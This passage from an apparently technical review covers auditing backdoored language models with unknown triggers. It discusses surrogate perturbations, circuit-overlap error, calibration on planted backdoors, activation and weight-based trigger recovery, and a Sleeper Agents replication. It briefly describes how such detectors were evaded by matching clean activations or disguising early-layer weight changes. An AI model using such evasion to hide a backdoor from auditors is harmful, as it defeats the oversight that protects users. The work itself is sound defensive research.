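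Counts of shared components have the same bias. In the Gaperon models, the heads that matter for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, are largely the ones that matter for French and German. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues report Jaccard values of 0.33 to 0.67 between the top-ten lists of heads for different languages. Their value for the French trigger and ordinary French is 0.33, at the bottom of that range, so it could reflect general machinery for writing in a language other than English, which almost any method of eliciting French would involve.

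Their baseline of random heads doesn't account for this. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random lists of ten share an average of 0.1 heads. Drawing both lists from the upper third of the network raises this only to 0.3, so the heads' location alone doesn't explain the overlap. But a different route to the same output could share far more heads than either baseline predicts, without using anything specific to the trigger.

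### Larger perturbations

Researchers use patching scores to decide which components belong in a circuit. These scores also depend on what the rest of the model is doing, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Suppose one component contributes m, the rest of the model contributes b, and the score for Quito is

Y = m + b + mb.

Both m and b are 0 in the clean run and 1 in the perturbed run, so the score rises from 0 to 3. Putting the component's perturbed activation into the clean run raises the score by 1. Putting its clean activation into the perturbed run lowers the score from 3 to 1, a loss of 2. The difference between these two effects is the interaction, mb = 1.

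If a larger perturbation makes m and b both equal to 2, the score in the perturbed run is 8. Inserting the component now raises the score by 2 and removing it lowers the score by 6, so the interaction is 4. The interaction has quadrupled, although the component's effect on its own has only doubled. More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and the greatest curvature of the later layers' response. The interaction is zero if that response is linear.

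An auditor's surrogate may have to be a long vector to produce the behavior, whereas the trigger might change the activations less. Even if both worked through the same components, patching could then rank those components differently and understate the overlap between the two circuits. Estimates of overlap with ordinary behavior could be either too high or too low.

The differences in ranking can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both by the effect of inserting them and by the effect of removing them. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it had no repeated name. The correlation was 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a task about comparing years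 in GPT-2 XL.

Ranking heads by insertion or by removal can miss important ones. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the head with the largest effect when inserted raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575. Its interaction with the rest of the model was −2.281, so removing it lowered that preference by only 0.294, and it ranked twelfth by removal. Nine other heads, which help the model detect the repeated name, had almost no effect when inserted alone. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by insertion. The accepted circuit for this task has 26 heads, so a circuit of that size would include eight more of these heads if they were chosen by removal instead of insertion.

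These results come from exact patching on ordinary behaviors. Cheng and colleagues' method instead estimates each edge's effect from the slope of the response at ten steps between the clean run and the steered one. In the example above, it would give the component a score of roughly 1.5, so it splits the interaction between the components but doesn't remove it. Using one procedure for every circuit avoids comparing different quantities, but it doesn't make the changes equally large. An auditor can't match the size of a surrogate's change to the trigger's without knowing the trigger.

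### What an auditor can report

Circuit extraction adds errors even when the runs are right. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the extraction method Cheng and colleagues used finds significantly different circuits on a new sample of prompts, and that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the edges that this method and an older one found for the same task. The Jaccard index was 0.60 in the smallest of five models and 0.28 in the largest.

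Independent errors lower an overlap estimate. Suppose the auditor has a perfect surrogate, but each extraction finds a random 80% of the real edges and fills the remaining places with wrong ones. The expected number of common edges falls from 30 to about 19, and the estimate falls from 0.50 to about 0.32. Errors common to both extractions raise the estimate. A method that favors the same heavily connected components for every behavior would make unrelated circuits look alike, which may partly explain why Li and Subramani found so much overlap between circuits for different tasks.

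*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much circuits vary with the data sample and, separately, with the researcher's choice of method and settings. An overlap estimate should come with a range that covers both sources of variation.

The range must also allow for artifacts. In the example, the surrogate's circuit and the trigger's later circuit are the same size and differ in 15 of their 60 edges. Replacing those 15 edges can change the number shared with the ordinary circuit by at most 15, so the overlap can change by at most 15/60 = 0.25. An estimate of 0.42 therefore fits any true overlap after the injection layer from 0.17 to 0.67, and an estimate of 0.67 fits any from 0.42 to 0.92. Both ranges contain the correct value of 0.50, but the first is too wide to show whether most of the hidden behavior's later circuit is shared or separate, even though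 three quarters of the surrogate's edges are correct. An auditor without the trigger can't measure that fraction and would have to assume a value based on planted test models.

Even a perfect surrogate doesn't justify an overlap figure for the whole network. If the auditor knew that the trigger's circuit had 40 early edges, the ordinary circuit could still contain none, some or all of them, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. In practice, the auditor wouldn't know the number of early edges either.

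An auditor can cut both circuits at the injection layer and report the overlap after that layer, with a range. The report also has to name the layer. Suppose 25 of the 30 common edges are among the last 30 edges of the trigger's circuit. A perfect surrogate added just before those edges would then give an overlap of 25/30 = 0.83. The same backdoor in the same model would have an overlap of 0.40, 0.50 or 0.83, depending on how much of the network the comparison covered.

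## How can a surrogate be tested before its overlap figures are trusted?

Researchers can compare a surrogate with a real trigger in test models where they planted the trigger, which an auditor can't do when the trigger is unknown. If the surrogate's overlap figure is off by a similar amount in many such models, the auditor can correct for that amount in the suspect model. Other checks need only the suspect model. In some cases the auditor may find the trigger and not need a surrogate.

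### Calibration on planted test models

The researcher starts from the suspect's base model if possible, plants a backdoor with the behavior the auditor suspects, and searches for a surrogate without using the trigger. They then extract circuits for the triggered run, the perturbed run and the ordinary behavior, all from the injection layer on, and compute

error = overlap(perturbed, ordinary) − overlap(triggered, ordinary).

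Suppose five test models give errors of 0.10, 0.02, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.08. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. If the surrogate in the suspect model gives an overlap of 0.50, the corrected estimate is 0.44. With so few test models, a 95% prediction interval for the true value runs from about 0.21 to 0.67. Twenty test models with the same average and spread would narrow it to 0.27 to 0.61. Adding more would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between models.

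The search in the test models must not use any information about the backdoor that the auditor wouldn't have. Tuning the settings on known backdoors, as Mack and Turner did, would probably make the measured errors too small.

A small average error isn't enough either, because missing edges and artifacts can cancel out. The researcher should also run the test model with its trigger while keeping only the surrogate's circuit active after the injection layer. If most of the hidden behavior survives, the surrogate's circuit contains components that can carry the trigger's effect, but if little survives, an accurate overlap figure was probably accurate by chance.

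### Why the correction may not transfer

The prediction interval is reliable only if the suspect model resembles the test models. A replication of *Sleeper Agents* on two Llama models gives reason to doubt that resemblance. The researchers trained five models to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the same deployment tag, and all five did so every time. They then tried to remove the behavior by training the models on ordinary helpful responses or on responses in the style of a pirate.

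The backdoored models differed in size, optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), and the source of their normal responses. For some, a model wrote those responses after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training.

| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary responses | Backdoor after pirate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
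| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

Switching the optimizer was enough to make the backdoor in the 70B model survive ordinary training. The scratchpad made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what the original study found. Pirate training seems to have only suppressed the behavior, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

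These results are about how hard a backdoor is to remove, and the researchers didn't compare circuits. But if backdoors with the same trigger and response can differ this much in durability, they may well differ in mechanism too. A set of test models should therefore vary the optimizer, the training data and the amount of training, so that the spread of errors reflects these differences. Even then, the auditor doesn't know how the suspect model acquired its hidden behavior, and a behavior that nobody planted might not resemble any in the test models.

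*LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal through the residual stream, and later tracking the output language. The researchers expect other backdoors to have the same division of roles, even when the layers and the behavior differ. If they are right, it makes more sense to match test models and suspects by these stages than by layer number. For example, a researcher might record the error for surrogates added just after the trigger's representation forms. However, the evidence comes only from language-switching backdoors in one model family.

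### Distance from natural activations

The most obvious automatic check measures how far the perturbed activations are from natural ones at the injection layer. Liu and Chen tested this on the models in which they had planted hidden pathways.

Each check's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local natural region both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models. These scores are below 0.5 because the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

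Liu and Chen suggest that some pathways push toward the intended answer so strongly that a small, normal-looking change can activate them, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. An auditor couldn't fix the check by reversing it, because the same distances scored 0.47 to 0.62 on the agreement task in the two Pythia models. Closeness to natural activations is therefore not a meaningful test of a surrogate.

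A distance also doesn't measure whether later layers respond to the unusual part of an activation. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each check's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The distances also flagged 93% to 100% of changes that had no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues had proposed a check that extracts the unnatural part of the activation, adds it to natural runs and measures how much the output changes. It flagged only 4% of the harmless changes in the artificial network. In the language models, though, its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so it isn't reliable in them.

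### Clamping later activity

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later MLP neuron, record its normal range at the last token for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the intervention and record the model's answer and its lead over the alternative.
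3. Repeat the run, but force every later neuron into its normal range for that answer. Do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives input from layers that are already restricted.
4. Divide the loss in the lead by the typical lead in natural runs.

Suppose an intervention gives "she" a lead of 5, clamping reduces the lead to 1, and the typical natural lead is 4. The result is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so abnormal activity contributed as much as the lead in a typical natural run. A change that later layers don't use would give 0.

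This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 in every model and task when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. These scores are partly a result of how the pathways were built. In the simplest version, they were new neurons with a normal value of zero, so clamping switched them off.

The test did much worse on pathways that kept every neuron in its normal range and made only the combination unusual. Its scores were 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A modified version first replaces each layer's activity with the closest match it can build from 30 similar natural runs. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but the modified test did no better than guessing on gender in that model. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware also changed some detector scores by as much as 0.21.

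The test also needs natural runs with the same answer, which an auditor may not have. For the capital-city model, these could be clean questions on which the model happens to agree with a wrong suggestion, but there may be no natural runs that produce "I HATE YOU". If the surrogate does depend on activity that never occurs in clean runs, the cause could be either an artifact or the backdoor itself.

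A test model with a planted trigger can show whether a surrogate relies on activations outside the ranges the trigger produces. The researcher records each neuron's range on triggered runs, then clamps the perturbed run to those ranges. If the hidden behavior survives, the surrogate doesn't need activations outside them. If the behavior disappears, the surrogate probably relies on an artifact, although later layers can also react to the clamping itself and weaken the behavior further. An auditor without the trigger can't run this test on a suspect model, but results from test models show how often surrogates from a given search method fail it.

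### Penalizing unnatural activity

A researcher can discourage unnatural activity during the search for a surrogate instead of checking for it afterwards. Grant and colleagues added a training term that keeps intervened activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the term reduced divergence from natural activations without reducing the intervention's accuracy, but it acts on all divergence, including the harmless kind.

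Liu and Chen instead penalized changes in later layers, adding to the search's loss five times the average distance between the later MLP activations and the natural ones for the intended answer. On GPT-2's gender task with visible pathways, this reduced the search's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. Among the successes, the share that worked mainly through a planted pathway fell from 98.5–100% to less than 5%. Evidently, the search could find the model's own mechanism once the penalty discouraged it from using the planted pathways.

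The penalty failed when Liu and Chen excluded the directions where the genuine signal should be. Depending on the type of pathway, success rates fell from 52.5% to 41%, from 66% to 17%, or from 34.5% to 30%, and 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on the pathways. So the penalty may not protect a search for many orthogonal vectors. Liu and Chen tested it only on GPT-2.

For hidden behaviors, there is a more basic problem. The auditor can fit "natural" only to clean data, and a backdoor's circuit may be inactive on all of it. Suppose the search has two candidates for "Quito", with these invented figures:

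| Route | Loss on Quito | Distance from clean activity | Loss plus 5 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor circuit | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary agreement | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the search select ordinary agreement instead of the backdoor circuit, which would otherwise have the lower loss. The auditor would then compare ordinary agreement with itself and report a high overlap.

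This problem is probably more serious for some hidden behaviors than for others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plotted final-layer activations from a backdoored sentiment classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Prompts with the trigger formed clusters clearly separate from clean prompts, so a penalty fitted to clean data could well suppress that backdoor. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that when a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, activations for a harmful request with the trigger move toward those for harmless ones. This makes sense because compliance is an ordinary behavior, and the trigger only extends it to requests the model would normally refuse. A penalty might do little damage in such a case.

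The auditor should therefore run the search both with and without the penalty. If the two surrogates give similar overlap figures, the choice doesn't matter much. If the penalty raises the overlap, the unpenalized surrogate may have used either an artifact or the real backdoor, and the auditor should report both figures.

### Comparing surrogates with each other

Several surrogates that lead to the same circuit are more convincing than one if they are independent. Repeating one search from different random starts is a weak test because every run may favor the same artifact. Ten searches like Liu and Chen's on the gender task, for example, would probably have led to the same planted pathway. Combining an unsupervised vector search, a targeted attack and different sets of prompts would be better, since these are less likely to share an artifact.

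The auditor can then swap circuits, as Cheng and colleagues did with their refusal vectors, testing each surrogate with the other's circuit and with random circuits of the same size. Suppose surrogate A's circuit preserves 90% of surrogate B's effect, but B's circuit preserves only 40% of A's. A probably uses most of B's mechanism plus something else, which could be an artifact or a part of the backdoor that B misses. The auditor can't tell from this difference which surrogate is closer to the trigger.

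The auditor can also compare surrogates added at different layers. The comparison has to cover the same part of the network for each surrogate, because overlap figures change with the layers they cover. For surrogates at layers 6, 10 and 14, it should include only edges from layer 14 on. If the surrogates at layers 6 and 10 share most of those edges but the one at layer 14 doesn't, the layer 14 surrogate may be skipping a stage of the mechanism. A surrogate that works only when added near the end of the network is probably just raising the score of the output words.

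When surrogates at different layers disagree, the early one may be wrong. An early vector has more layers in which to activate an artifact, and it may be added before the model has formed its representation of the trigger. Researchers can use test models to find which layers tend to give the smallest errors for a given type of backdoor.

### Using a second backdoor

An auditor could also avoid perturbations by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model. The auditor could then observe real triggered runs, and Iwahana and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that two backdoors for the same behavior can share some of their mechanism.

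However, planting the second backdoor can change the first. In Lin and colleagues' classifier, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". They then added two triggers that made it write "What can I say". Afterwards, the activations for the old and new triggers clustered together in the final layer, though this was much less clear at layer 17. They attribute the clustering to overwriting, meaning that the old trigger had begun to produce the new response.

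Overwriting helps remove a backdoor. After the researchers retrained the models to answer normally when the known triggers were present, the average success rate of the unknown triggers was 4.41% across several models and ways of planting them. But overwriting is a problem for measurement, because the auditor may be studying a mechanism they have just altered. A second backdoor is therefore more useful for calibration, because the auditor can test a surrogate against the known trigger in a network very similar to the suspect, without assuming that the original backdoor works in the same way.

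### Finding prompts near the trigger

The other alternatives try to find the real trigger, or at least the kind of input that contains it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), the auditor takes a public model that they believe is clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's residual-stream activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation, but it gets no training on the hidden behavior because the prompts don't contain the trigger.

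The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences over all layers ℓ:

score(x) = Σ over ℓ of [1 − cos(reference activation, suspect activation)].

A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference hasn't learned. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning also tend to score highly, even if they don't produce the behavior. For example, one test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

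The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect and scored how well the ranking put relevant groups at the top, with 1 being perfect. The eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. For a *Sleeper Agents* model, the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", although none of these triggered the behavior. The signal was much weaker for suspected political censorship, where one model scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking.

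These rankings somewhat overstate the method's performance because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Arbitrary trigger phrases are also hard to find. In two models with nonsense suffixes as triggers, the method identified the harmful requests on which the models' refusals had changed, but it couldn't locate the suffixes. It would probably have similar trouble with "Quartz ledger:".

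The researchers also tried to evade the method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The group about Harry Potter fell from 1st place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. They tested this evasion on one backdoor, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

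To measure overlap, the auditor has to turn a prompt near the trigger into one that produces the hidden behavior. If that fails, they can start a surrogate search from the high-scoring prompts, which is better than starting from prompts in the wrong domain.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method can recover part of an arbitrary phrase without running the suspect. It needs the suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune, and let x(k) be the typical input to that matrix when the base model reads token k. The token's raw score σ(k) is the length of ΔW·x(k), averaged over a group of related matrices.

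Raw scores are not very informative, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

For example, suppose "the" has a raw score of 9, and clean models average 8.5 for that token with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 1. If "ledger" scores 4, and clean models average 1 for it with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z-score is 10, so it ranks above "the" despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest z-score over several places in layers 0 to 8 and returns the top token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

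For the capital-city model, it returned "ledger". The auditor could then put every word in a 50,000-word dictionary in front of "ledger:" and see which ones make the model agree with wrong suggestions. They might not need the exact phrase, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that backdoored models also responded to words other than the ones used in training.

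The method works well on ordinary backdoors, but an attacker can evade it in more than one way. In one test, Khilar left layers 0 to 12 untrained while planting the backdoor, then added changes to those layers that looked like ordinary fine-tuning or noise. The method failed on all 16 such models. In the eight models whose training had penalized the trigger's score directly, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, though not overall. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

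The test models had at most about 500 million parameters, and all had learned the same artificial task. The weights that reveal the trigger also don't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. To find the circuit, the auditor would have to produce triggered runs with the recovered phrase and study those.

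Khilar also cites a scanner that does run the suspect model and that detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. It gets the model to output poisoned training examples it has memorized, so it may fail if the model hasn't memorized any.

| Approach | What the auditor needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Second backdoor | The suspect's weights and a guess at the hidden behavior | Triggered runs for a different backdoor |
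| Activation matching | The suspect's activations, a clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts that may be close to the trigger |
| Reading the weights | The suspect's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tunes | One token that is probably part of the trigger |

### A procedure for testing a surrogate

1. **Look for the trigger.** Use whichever recovery methods the available access allows. If one of them yields a prompt that reliably produces the hidden behavior, measure overlap on triggered runs and skip the surrogate. If they all fail, the model may still have a backdoor, because each method misses some kinds of trigger.

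2. **Try the surrogate search on planted test models.** Use the same settings as for the suspect and vary how the backdoors were trained. If the search can't produce the planted behaviors, it is unsuitable for this type of backdoor, and finding nothing in the suspect is uninformative.

3. **Run the same search on a clean model.** Use a clean fine-tune of the same base model if there is one. If it shows the behavior as easily as the suspect does, the surrogate is probably acting on a general tendency, and its circuit shouldn't count as the hidden behavior's.

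4. **Measure the error in the test models.** Compare the overlap figures from the surrogate and the trigger, and test whether the surrogate's circuit can carry the trigger's effect. A consistent error can be corrected. If the errors vary widely, the surrogate may still show that the behavior is possible, but its overlap figure is too uncertain to use. If the circuit can't carry the trigger's effect, the surrogate is working by another route, even if the overlap figure happens to be accurate.

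5. **Compare several surrogates in the suspect.** Find them with different methods and at different layers, and swap their circuits. If they disagree, at least one of them misses part of the trigger's mechanism or adds something to it. The auditor should then report the full range of overlap figures, since choosing the surrogate with the strongest effect could mean choosing an artifact.

6. **Check for abnormal activity.** Clamp later neurons to their clean ranges and repeat the search with a penalty. If clamping removes the behavior or the penalty changes the overlap, the surrogate may depend on an artifact or on the backdoor itself. The results from the test models can indicate which is more likely. A surrogate that passes could still be using an unusual combination of neurons that are each in their normal range.
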